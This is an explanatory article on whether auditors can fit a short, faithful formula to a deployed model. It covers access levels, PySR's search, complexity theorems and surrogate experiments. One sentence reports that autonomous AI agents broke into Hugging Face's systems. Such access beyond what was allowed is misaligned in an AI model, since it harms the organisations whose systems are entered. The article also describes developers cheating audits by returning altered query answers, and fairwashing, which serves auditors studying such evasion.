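# Can Auditors Get a Faithful Formula for a Deployed Model's Decision Rule?

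## What auditors ask for and how a formula is fitted to a model

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to score people, for example on how likely a borrower is to default or a patient is to die within six months. These models learn from past cases and store what they learn in thousands, sometimes billions, of numerical settings, which nobody can read as a list of reasons. An audit systematically checks a system against criteria set beforehand. An auditor who cannot read a model directly may fit a short equation to its behaviour and report that equation as the model's logic. The equation's value depends on what the auditor could see, how the search for it worked, and what the auditor claims it shows.

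### Who audits, and what they can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited. Internal auditors work for the organisation. External auditors are independent but hired by it. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, are not hired by it. Legal requirements to audit are fairly recent. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

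The New York audit has to report selection or scoring rates and the ratios between groups. These ratios can show that one group does worse, but not which input is responsible or where a threshold lies. A formula would let an outsider see which inputs count and by how much, recompute a single applicant's result and check the rule against the law. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may also have a right to an explanation. Equations are well regarded for this purpose. A review of symbolic regression, *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), defines a model as interpretable if its input-output relationship "can be logically or mathematically traced in a succinct manner".

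A formula can describe either the decision rule or the whole deployed system. The decision rule maps a person's or a case's data to the system's score or decision. The deployed system is the model in use together with its data preparation, thresholds, overrides and human steps. A formula can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about what happens to applicants, for instance if a loan officer overturns every tenth refusal. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules leave open whether the audit must cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

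Auditors have roughly three levels of access. With queries only (black-box access), the auditor submits made-up inputs and reads the outputs. With past decisions, the auditor has records of cases the system has already handled but cannot submit new ones. With weights and code (white-box access), the auditor can inspect the model's numerical settings, follow a calculation through and alter it. "Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box, but its definition varies. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves it for access to the logs and configuration of a deployed system without the model's weights. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties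 have grey-box access and regulators have something between the two. Outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access.

A weakness of past decisions is that the auditor cannot choose the cases. New York's audits use historical data by default, and the rules allow invented test cases only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules also forbid the auditor to infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity, so applicants with either one unrecorded are left out of the analysis of that attribute.

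Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query the model. They say queries test the actual model, let the auditor try cases that have not yet arisen, and reveal few trade secrets. Casper and colleagues see query access as limited, because no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try.

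*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggests that the kind of access an auditor needs depends on the task. Its experiment trained small neural networks to audit other small models. When the task was to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, the auditor had to detect a developer who cheated by answering some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. These were toy models with five inputs, so the figures will not carry over to a real lender. The second result is still a problem for anyone who fits a formula from queries alone, because the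 formula describes whatever the developer chose to send back.

Auditors may not even be able to query a model. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

### Three claims about one formula

A closed-form formula is a finite expression built from named inputs, constants and standard operations. A symbolic surrogate is a short formula or rule list that an analyst fits to another model's inputs and outputs and uses to represent that model. Some deployed models are themselves a short formula, a points table or a rule list. These inherently simple models need no surrogate, because their operator can publish the model itself.

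The sentence "the model follows this formula" can mean three different things. The weakest is that the formula and the model agree on the cases tested. Output fidelity measures how closely their outputs agree on a stated set of cases. It compares the formula with the model, not with the world, so a formula can match a bad model perfectly. Average fidelity can also be high even when the fit is bad for a few people or cases, so auditors need subgroup fidelity, which is the same measure taken separately for each group.

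A bolder reading is that the surrogate also agrees with the model on new kinds of case. These out-of-distribution cases are inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in the data used to fit or test the surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a scale that runs from fidelity on a finite set of points to full equivalence, where the surrogate g and the model h satisfy g(x) = h(x) for every x in the domain of interest. An auditor who has tested 10,000 cases has measured fidelity only on those cases, and needs a further argument to claim agreement on any others.

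Even a surrogate that is fully equivalent to the model may reach the same outputs by different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the surrogate's steps correspond to the model's. The natural test is an intervention, in which the auditor changes an internal quantity of the model and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In neural networks, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. Some first train a transcoder, a more readable component that imitates one or more of the network's layers.

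These distinctions also appear in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST. It separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the system's decisions, and defines an accurate explanation as one that correctly reflects the reason for an output or the system's process. It adds that a brief explanation may be easy to understand but not describe the system fully.

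The claims an auditor can make therefore depend on their access to the model. With a file of past decisions, they can check whether the formula agrees with the model on recorded cases. With queries, they can also test unusual cases they construct. To make claims about the model's computation, they need the weights, or at least a way to run interventions on them.

### A closed form is cheap, a short one is not

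Asking a company for "the formula" of its neural network sounds demanding. Strictly speaking it is not, because a trained network already is one. With a single hidden layer of m units and a common choice of unit, the network computes

f(x) = c + v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ·max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ)

where x is the list of inputs and training has fixed all the other symbols as numbers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and passes the result on. Further layers nest such expressions inside one another. The whole is finite, uses only standard operations and is exact for every input. It even matches the computation. But a modest network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 1,023,001 constants, and a large language model has billions. An operator could print all this and hand it over, and the auditor would be no wiser.

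So auditors are really asking for a short formula, which may have to be less accurate, because some functions have no short exact formula. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, audit 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical inputs. It could only query the models. For each one, it wrote a surrogate made of linear terms, hinge terms (zero up to a cut point and sloping after it) and products of two inputs. These surrogates had a median of 128 terms and reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs (an R² of 0.976). A human analyst's surrogate of 42 terms reached 95.9%, but it was also built by a different method, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone. Neither version can be read at a glance. Liu and Yang describe the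 longer one as a description that one can test, and expect a shorter one to lose fidelity.

### How PySR searches for a formula

Symbolic regression searches possible formulas for a short one that fits the data well. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) presents PySR, an open-source package for symbolic regression, as an aid to scientists looking for laws in measurements. To apply it to a model, an analyst replaces the measurements with the model's outputs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes software that automates this for neural networks by recording the inputs and outputs of a network, or of one of its components, and passing the pairs to PySR.

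PySR stores each candidate formula as an expression tree. In the tree for 0.3 × income − debt, the minus sign is at the top, with debt on one branch and the multiplication sign on the other. Below the multiplication sign are 0.3 and income. This tree has five nodes, and by default PySR measures a formula's complexity by its number of nodes.

The search imitates breeding. It starts from several separate populations of small random formulas, by default 31 populations of 27 each according to PySR's *API Reference*. The program draws a few formulas at random from a population and holds a tournament, which the best-fitting formula usually wins. It penalizes formulas of a length that is already common in the population, so that both short and long candidates remain. The program then copies the winner and mutates the copy by swapping one operator for another, slightly changing a constant, adding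 a node or cutting off a branch. Occasionally it performs a crossover instead, in which two winners exchange branches. The new formulas replace the oldest members of the population rather than the worst, a rule Cranmer adopted because it keeps a population from settling too early on one type of formula.

After many such rounds, the program simplifies formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It does not simplify at every step because a redundant formula may be one mutation away from a useful one. In Cranmer's example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may fit the data well. Formulas also migrate between populations. Throughout, the program keeps a list of the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity, and the search returns this list rather than a single equation.

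To suggest one entry, PySR computes a score for each, the fall in log loss per unit of added complexity:

score = (ln L₁ − ln L₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

Here L₂ and C₂ are the loss (by default the mean squared error) and complexity of the formula being scored, and L₁ and C₁ are those of the next simpler one on the list. Suppose the losses are 0.040 at five nodes, 0.010 at seven and 0.009 at nine. The seven-node formula scores ln(4)/2, about 0.69, and the nine-node formula about 0.05. The default setting picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose loss is at most about 1.5 times the lowest on the list. The limit here is 0.0135, which rules out the five-node formula, so the seven-node one is chosen. A formula scores high when it adds a lot of accuracy for little extra length, regardless of who benefits from the gain.

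Much of the result depends on the analyst's choices. PySR's default operators are plus, minus, times and divide, so the analyst has to add a comparison operator before a formula can contain a sharp threshold. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* advises using as few operators as possible, which speeds up the search but also narrows what it can find. The analyst sets the maximum size (30 by default) and can count some operators or variables as more complex than others. A variable assigned a high complexity will tend to stay out of the short formulas, and one left out of the data cannot appear at all. The analyst can also choose which formula to use, since PySR's *Features and Options* describes a full table of equations, each with its loss and complexity, from which the user can take any row. The search is random, so two runs may return different formulas unless the analyst fixes the random seed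 and turns off parallel processing.

None of this is improper. Cranmer argues that the best definition of a simple expression is the one its user finds most interpretable, which is good advice for a physicist. In an audit, however, the people the formula concerns usually don't choose it.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender's model accepts applicants with incomes above 30,000, except in one district, where the threshold is 45,000. Of 10,000 applicants, 200 live in the district, and 100 of those earn between the two thresholds. An auditor fits the formula "income above 30,000".

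| Applicants | Number | Formula and model agree | Output fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Outside the district | 9,800 | 9,800 | 100% |
| In the district | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The 99% figure is correct, but in the district the formula is no more accurate than a coin toss. Every error there is an "accept" for someone the model turns down, 100 people in all. If the lender published the formula to make its model look fair, it would be fairwashing, which means presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. An auditor in a hurry could also publish the formula without intending to mislead anyone.

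A better formula is "Income above 30,000 + 15,000 × district", where district is 1 for residents and 0 for everyone else. It is still short, with seven nodes against three, and it agrees with the model in every case. If PySR found it, the default rule would select it because its loss is zero. But PySR can find it only if the analyst allowed a comparison operator and kept the district among the inputs. The search also has few relevant cases to work with. With 10,000 rows, PySR by default compares candidates during the search on random batches of 256. A batch contains between two and three of the disputed applicants on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none.

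The kind of access affects what the auditor is likely to notice. An auditor who checked 100 randomly chosen past decisions would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing every disputed case. With query access, the auditor could submit the same applicant, with an income of 40,000, from every district and find the exception quickly, but only if they thought to vary the district.

Suppose the lender then advertises in the district, and 2,000 of the next 10,000 applicants live there, half of them between the thresholds. The model's agreement with the short formula drops to 90%, although neither has changed.

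The seven-node formula still predicts the model's decisions after this shift, but it may misdescribe the computation. The model might subtract 15,000 from the income of everyone in the district and then apply a single threshold of 30,000, rather than use two thresholds. Both versions make the same decisions, so an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of queries about whole applications. An auditor with the weights and code could look for an adjusted income inside the model, raise it by 15,000 for a district resident with an income of 40,000, and see whether the refusal changes to an acceptance.

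## What mathematics says about short exact formulas

The invented lender's rule had an exact formula of seven nodes, but counting shows that very few rules have one that short. Suppose a model takes 20 yes/no inputs, such as whether an applicant owns a home. The inputs combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A decision rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Only 2^1001 − 1 strings have at most 1,000 bits (about 140 typed characters), and in any fixed language each string describes at most one rule. So at most one rule in 2^1,047,575 has an exact description of 1,000 bits or fewer.

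Allowing errors hardly helps if the rule has no pattern. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers a rule whose answers come from coin tosses. Any given formula will match about half of the answers. The chance that it matches three quarters of them is below e^(−131,072), so even among 2^1001 formulas, the chance that any does so is negligible. Almost every rule therefore disagrees with every 1,000-bit formula on at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao's argument works for descriptions up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers, or roughly 189,000 bits here. Rao claims the result for descriptions almost as long as the table, which goes too far. A description that stored the answers for 60% of the combinations and gave the more common answer for all the rest would be much shorter than the table and wrong on at most 20% of the combinations.

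Trained models are not random rules, however. A small neural network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has 1,101 constants. At 16 bits each, they take up 17,616 bits, less than 2% of the table's length. The network is therefore one of the rare rules with a fairly short description, though we cannot tell from counting alone whether it also has a 1,000-bit description. A model that beats chance on new cases must also have picked up a pattern, because past cases would hold no information about new ones if coin tosses had determined the answers. But it may also have picked up accidental detail that no short formula reproduces exactly.

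### Kolmogorov complexity and the gap theorem

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to discuss a particular model rather than the average rule. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) of a function g is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program in one language runs in another with an interpreter attached. A closed-form formula also becomes a program when an interpreter is attached, so a rule without a short program has no short formula either.

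K has two drawbacks as a measure for auditors. First, anyone can put an upper bound on K by writing a program, but no general procedure can compute its exact value. Second, a short program may not be readable, as with ciphers, whose effect on an input nobody can follow by eye.

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, a model f and an explanation g differ on at least one input if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant. To prove it, suppose g agreed with f everywhere. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The proof is correct but follows almost directly from the definition of K, and it does not show how many inputs f and g disagree on.

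Rao uses the theorem to show that the worst error of a much simpler explanation is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes/no decision, that means at least one wrong answer among the million combinations. For a score rounded to three decimals, it means an error of at least 0.001. On a continuous scale, two scores can be arbitrarily close, so the guaranteed minimum error is zero.

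Rao also claims, wrongly, that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero when each combination of inputs is weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose one of the 20 inputs marks applicants under 18, who never apply. The model accepts adults who own a home and rejects all other adults. For the 524,288 combinations that include the under-18 mark, its answers are as irregular as coin tosses, so K(f) is around half a million bits. The formula "accept home owners" is far simpler, and its average error is exactly zero.

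Rao's proof does not hold when some inputs never occur. For this case, it constructs a simpler model that matches f on every input that does occur. It derives a contradiction by assuming that this model plus a list of corrections is shorter than the shortest description of f, but the list may be half a million bits long. When every input occurs, the average error must be above zero, but it can be as small as the frequency of the rarest input.

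The home-owner formula would be useful to an auditor because it is exact for everyone who applies. The auditor could no longer rely on it if the lender began taking applications from 17-year-olds. The gap theorem rules out only a much simpler formula that is right on every conceivable input, including kinds of cases that nobody has seen.

### More inputs, longer formulas?

Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as a model takes more inputs. The argument is about Lipschitz functions, meaning scores that change by at most L times the distance between two points in the input space. A sharp threshold breaks this condition. If each of d inputs runs from 0 to 1, a grid with m cells along each input, recording the score at the center of each cell, has an error of at most L√d/(2m). When L is 1 and the permitted error is 0.05, two inputs need 15 cells a side, or 225 in all. Twenty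 inputs need 45 a side, or about 10^33 in all.

The grid always works, but a much shorter formula often exists. For example, the plain average of 20 inputs meets the same condition and fits on one line. The grid therefore gives an upper bound on the length needed, whereas a claim of exponential growth requires a lower bound. Rao's lower bound puts the worst error of a k-bit explanation at L/2^(k/d) or more, up to a constant factor, so the length needed for an error δ grows like d × log(L/δ), which is only linear in the number of inputs, d. Rao states this result for every Lipschitz function, which cannot be right because a constant score is also Lipschitz.

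A counting argument shows that formula length must grow exponentially for some functions. On a grid with nine cells a side, each cell can hold a small bump, pointing up or down and slightly taller than 0.05, while the slopes stay within L = 1. Any formula accurate to 0.05 reveals which way each bump points, so some of these functions need formulas with at least one bit per bump.

| Inputs | Cells in Rao's grid | Bits that some bumpy scores need | Constants in a weighted sum |
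|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 81 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 59,049 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.5 billion | 11 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^33 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 21 |

Knowing the number of inputs is not enough to tell where in this range a trained model lies. Rao adds a more hopeful result, in which the exponent depends on the number of dimensions the data fill. If cases with 1,000 inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10.

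For an explanation of a single decision, which only has to hold within a distance r of that case, Rao gives a length of the order of log(Lr/δ), with no exponential growth. But the proof works only when r is at most δ/L. One constant is then accurate enough, and an applicant would learn only that people almost identical to them get almost the same score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's program looks up the right constant for each small region, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store those constants.

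Rao's best-known conclusion is a regulatory impossibility theorem, which states that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao reasons that a sufficiently complex model exceeds what a person can take in, so any understandable explanation contains errors, and that these errors stop being negligible as the model becomes more complex. The gap theorem implies that the errors exist but not that they grow, because the minimum error is the smallest difference between two outputs, which does not depend on the model's complexity.

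The theorem therefore applies if a regulator requires the formula to be right on every conceivable input, but not if the regulator asks for 99% agreement among actual applicants. Rao's practical advice is still sound. A regulation should specify the maximum length and maximum error of an explanation together, because for some models no formula meets both limits.

### Adding the model's performance

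*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) relates the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. It covers models that choose outputs at random, as chatbots do, and uses Q(y|x) for the probability of output y given input x. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. A printout of the weights would qualify. But they estimate that a person reading day and night for a year gets through about 4 billion bits, and a model with a billion parameters has 16 billion. They therefore treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

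Their main result is an inequality:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2·log(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is the input, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over cases. The first term is the expected log perplexity, which is low when the model gives correct outputs a high probability. ℓ(X) is the length of the explanation in bits. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model.

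The proof uses compression. Anyone with the explanation can work out Q, then use a standard code that gives an output of probability Q a code word of about −log Q bits. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces Y from X, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

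Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is a text whose shortest program has 10,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 2^(−2,000). A completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt then needs 8,000 bits, give or take the constant. For a worse model that gives the text a probability of 2^(−9,000), the explanation might need only 1,000 bits.

The inequality sets no useful minimum for a single yes/no decision, because "print yes" and "print no" are both very short programs, so C(Y|X) never exceeds a small constant. "The model accepts this applicant with probability 0.93" is a completely faithful explanation of that one decision. The inequality is more restrictive if a whole file of decisions counts as one output. For a model without randomness, an exact formula must then be about as long as the shortest program that reproduces all the decisions from the applicants'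 data. This is the gap theorem restricted to the cases on file, and for a regular model the length may be small.

Long generated text, by contrast, leaves room for a large C(Y|X), because a 500-word answer takes up about 16,000 bits. But the reason a text is hard to compress also matters. If outputs vary at random, the model's log perplexity has to include that randomness anyway. Suzuki and Wang show that if entropy, the average unpredictability of the output, replaces C in the inequality, no minimum length for the explanation follows. Long explanations become necessary when the correct output is fixed but no short program produces it, as with a patternless string that the model has to memorize. They concede that there is little hope of calculating E[C(Y|X)] for a real application, and they treat the claim that no short program writes good text as a hypothesis supported by the history of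 language models.

They also prove that a nearly optimal model can have a far shorter description than the process it predicts. They take a simple distribution and shift a small amount of probability between two outputs, one of which takes a very long program to specify. An exact description of the altered distribution has to identify that output, so it must be long too. The original distribution has a short description and predicts almost as well.

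The inequality also applies to a model's internal computation if we count its internal values as part of the output. A yes/no model then has a long output too, so a complete account of its steps may have to be long even if a formula for its decisions can be short. Several different accounts may also fit the same network.

### The cost of checking an explanation

A short explanation of a single decision can still be very hard for outsiders to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees randomly drawn cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. Each explanation gives a simple rule and the region around the case where that rule is supposed to match the model. To test the explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region.

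Let λ be the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs on the order of 1/λ cases. With far fewer, any auditor will misjudge the share of bad explanations at least a third of the time for some model and some explanations. They also give a method that works with about 1/λ cases. If a region holds one applicant in a million, a file of 10,000 applicants will usually contain nobody in that region to compare with.

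Regions can be far smaller than that even when the model is simple. In one example, the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model rejects those on the middle sphere and accepts the rest. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either misclassifies at least a sixth of the cases in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

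A single formula for everyone avoids this problem. Its region is the whole population, so λ is 1, and the number of cases needed depends on the precision the auditor wants, not on the number of inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention this only as an extreme, since such an explanation would replace the model altogether, but that is the purpose of a symbolic surrogate. They add that a close match is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an accurate explanation can still mislead in other ways.

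Checking overall agreement takes far fewer queries than ruling out rare exceptions. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) considers an auditor who knows the surrogate completely and can choose each query based on earlier answers. It proves that if one bad region is hidden among many that look identical to the auditor, no strategy beats blind search. Suppose the lender's exception applied to one of 5,000 postcodes. An auditor with no hint would have to try about 2,500 of them on average to find it, while an auditor with the code could look for the exception there.

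A cooperative operator can do much of the auditor's work when the claim is about an average, such as that the formula and the model agree on 98% of generated test cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a protocol in which the operator evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor only on the order of 1/g, where g is the size of the discrepancy the auditor wants to catch. For a discrepancy of one percentage point, the operator would evaluate 10,000 cases and the auditor 100, ignoring constant factors.

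### The difficulty of finding the best formula

Someone has to find a formula before anyone can check it. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, prove that no fast method always finds the best-fitting formula unless every problem in the class NP also has a fast solution, which few computer scientists expect. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

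Virgolin and Pissis base their proof on the puzzle of whether a given set of numbers, each usable any number of times, can add up to an exact target. For example, 6, 9 and 20 can make 44 (20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) but not 43. With many large numbers, the puzzle is NP-hard. Virgolin and Pissis turn it into a data set with a single case, whose inputs are the given numbers and whose output is the target, and they allow formulas to use only addition. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so any method that always found the best formula would also solve the puzzle. Allowing free constants does not make the problem easier, because adding a second case with all inputs and the output at zero forces the constant to be zero.

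This setting differs greatly from an audit because the data set has one or two cases, only an exact match counts, and long formulas incur no penalty. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) gives another proof that covers nested expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³). Finding the shortest logical reason for a decision can be harder still. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) cites a 2001 result by Umans that places such problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether there is a short rule that holds for every input, so even checking a proposed answer may require searching through all the inputs.

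All these results concern the hardest instances, and typical ones may be much easier. The results still affect how to interpret a search like PySR's, which returns the best formula it found, not necessarily the best that exists. An auditor can test a good formula however it was found, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no good formula exists. An operator should therefore not be able to use a failed search as proof that its model has no short formula.

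### Short formulas with a stated error

These theorems leave open the possibility of a short formula that is slightly wrong by a known amount. Rao writes κ(δ) for the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ. When δ is zero and every conceivable input counts, κ equals the complexity of the model itself. How fast κ falls once some error is allowed depends on the model, and no general theorem gives the rate. PySR's list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity is a practical estimate of this curve. It tends to overestimate the curve, since a better formula may exist at any length. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, and recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

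In Liu and Yang's audits of stroke models, the language model's surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, and the human analyst's by 0.186. A difference of 0.126 moves a predicted risk of 50% to about 53%, and a risk of 10% to about 11%. The language model found formulas this close in a median of 16 minutes per audit, even though the general problem is hard. But its formulas were not short, with a median of 128 terms.

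## Experiments on whether a fitted formula predicts the model's outputs

An auditor cannot learn from the theorems whether a particular model has a short formula with a small error. To find out, researchers fit formulas to trained models and measure how well the two agree. In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019), Alaa and van der Schaar proposed replacing a trained model with a formula built from Meijer G-functions, a very general family of functions with adjustable parameters. Particular parameter settings produce polynomials, exponentials and other familiar functions. The parameters vary smoothly, so a computer can tune them in small corrective steps, as in neural network training, instead of trying formulas one at a time.

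NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and its reviewers liked the approach but criticised the limited evaluation and asked whether the formulas were really interpretable. A follow-up, *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020), reported that one to five G-functions were enough to approximate a model trained on real data, but a formula with few terms is still unreadable if each term is an unfamiliar function. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) argues that training is very unlikely to produce parameters that anyone can interpret, and it builds its own formulas from simpler functions.

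### Networks that isolate one relationship

The clearest successes come from physics. Tan and colleagues, the developers of SymTorch, trained graph neural networks to predict the accelerations of four interacting particles. In each graph network, a pair network takes two particles and computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a particle network converts the total into an acceleration. They used PySR to fit formulas to two of the numbers in the messages and checked whether the formulas had the form of the true force law. They tried four laws (a spring, electric charges, and forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r², where r is the distance), which gives eight formulas for each type of network.

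All eight formulas had the right form when each message held two numbers, the same as the number of force components in a two-dimensional simulation, but only four did when each message held 100. Even with two numbers, each formula for the electric force covered only one direction. The two types of network predicted the accelerations about equally well, with average errors of 0.25 and 0.26 for the 1/r force. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a network's accuracy that a formula for one of its parts will be easy to find.

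The difference arises because the messages to a particle add up, just as the forces on it do. To get the right acceleration for any set of neighbours, the particle network must compute it as a linear function of the summed messages. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, this function normally has an inverse, so each number in the message must be a fixed weighted sum of the true force components. With 100 numbers, the function has no inverse, and the network can spread the force across many of them.

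Splitting the network also makes the search easier. If the pair network and the particle network each have a million candidate formulas, fitting them separately means searching two million candidates, whereas fitting the raw data means searching all trillion combinations. Tan and colleagues found that symbolic regression on the raw data did not recover the forces.

For the 1/r and 1/r² laws, the successful formulas left out the mass of the particle receiving the message because the pair network had learned accelerations instead of forces. Both lead to the same predictions, but anyone who read the formula as the force would have named the wrong quantity.

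A second experiment used physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalises violations of a known differential equation. Tan and colleagues trained each network on only ten data points, then sampled 5,000 of its outputs and ran PySR on them.

| System | True solution | Formula fitted to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Travelling wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
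| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.900t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The match is impressive, but the training objective included the governing equation, so the networks could learn little else. Tan and colleagues warn that without such constraints, a network may split one relationship across several components, none of which yields a meaningful formula. A lender's model has no governing equation, and nobody knows beforehand which relationship to isolate.

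### A formula can be more accurate than its model

An auditor has to compare a formula with the model, but these experiments compare it with nature. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues, on the Lorenz system (a set of three equations with chaotic solutions), shows why the difference matters. A network received ten measurements at a time, compressed them to three numbers, and used a small inner network to predict how those numbers would change. PySR then produced three formulas to replace the inner network.

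On a held-out stretch of the trajectory used for training, the replacement raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7, which is still small compared with a variance of about 8,600. On 200 new trajectories, however, the formulas had a substantially lower average error than the network. Their outputs must therefore differ from the network's on those trajectories, so an auditor who published such a formula would be describing a more accurate model than the one in use.

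### Formulas for a single neighbourhood

When no short formula fits a whole model, an analyst can try to fit one around a single case. The established method is LIME, which makes small changes to the case, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, fits a formula by symbolic regression instead and also uses real cases near the original. Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on five cases from each of eight datasets, testing the explanations on 500 fresh points around each case.

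SLIME did much better overall. On the six classification datasets, its formula gave the same class as the model for at least 95% of nearby points, weighted by closeness, in 28 of 30 cases. LIME's formula did so in 18. LIME ran with its default settings, which sample a wider area than the test neighbourhoods, so the comparison may favour SLIME.

One of the two failures involves an applicant in a German credit dataset. For the applicant's own data, the formula's probabilities matched the model's almost exactly, but at the nearby points the formula and the model gave the same class only 5% of the time. An applicant who checked the formula against their own result would find it correct, but it would usually mislead them about how the model would have classified a slightly different application.

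The other two datasets involved predicting a number, either a house price or the strength of concrete. LIME's R² was below zero in nine of ten cases, which means that its explanation was less accurate than simply giving the average of the model's nearby outputs. SLIME's R² was below zero in four. One of these four formulas, for a house price in California, was

−0.36·x₂ + 1.43·x₀/x₅

where x₀ is the median income of the area, x₂ the average number of rooms and x₅ the average number of people in a household. The second term looks sensible, since it makes homes more expensive where incomes are high and households small. But the formula's R² was −0.17, and it missed the model's predictions by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Readers could not have told from the formula that it fits badly.

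### Formulas in place of language-model layers

Besides fitting formulas to a language model's arithmetic, Tan and colleagues used formulas to replace parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block that takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. This is far too many for PySR, so they first used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the numbers vary most. They kept 32 directions for the inputs and eight for the outputs, then used PySR to fit one formula for each output direction, with the 32 input directions as variables.

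They measured the damage by the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79, meaning it was about as uncertain of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among 10.79 equally likely ones. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced the least sensitive layers first. For comparison, they also tried compressing the inputs and outputs while keeping the original block, and removing the block.

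| Layers changed | Compression and formulas | Compression only | Block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

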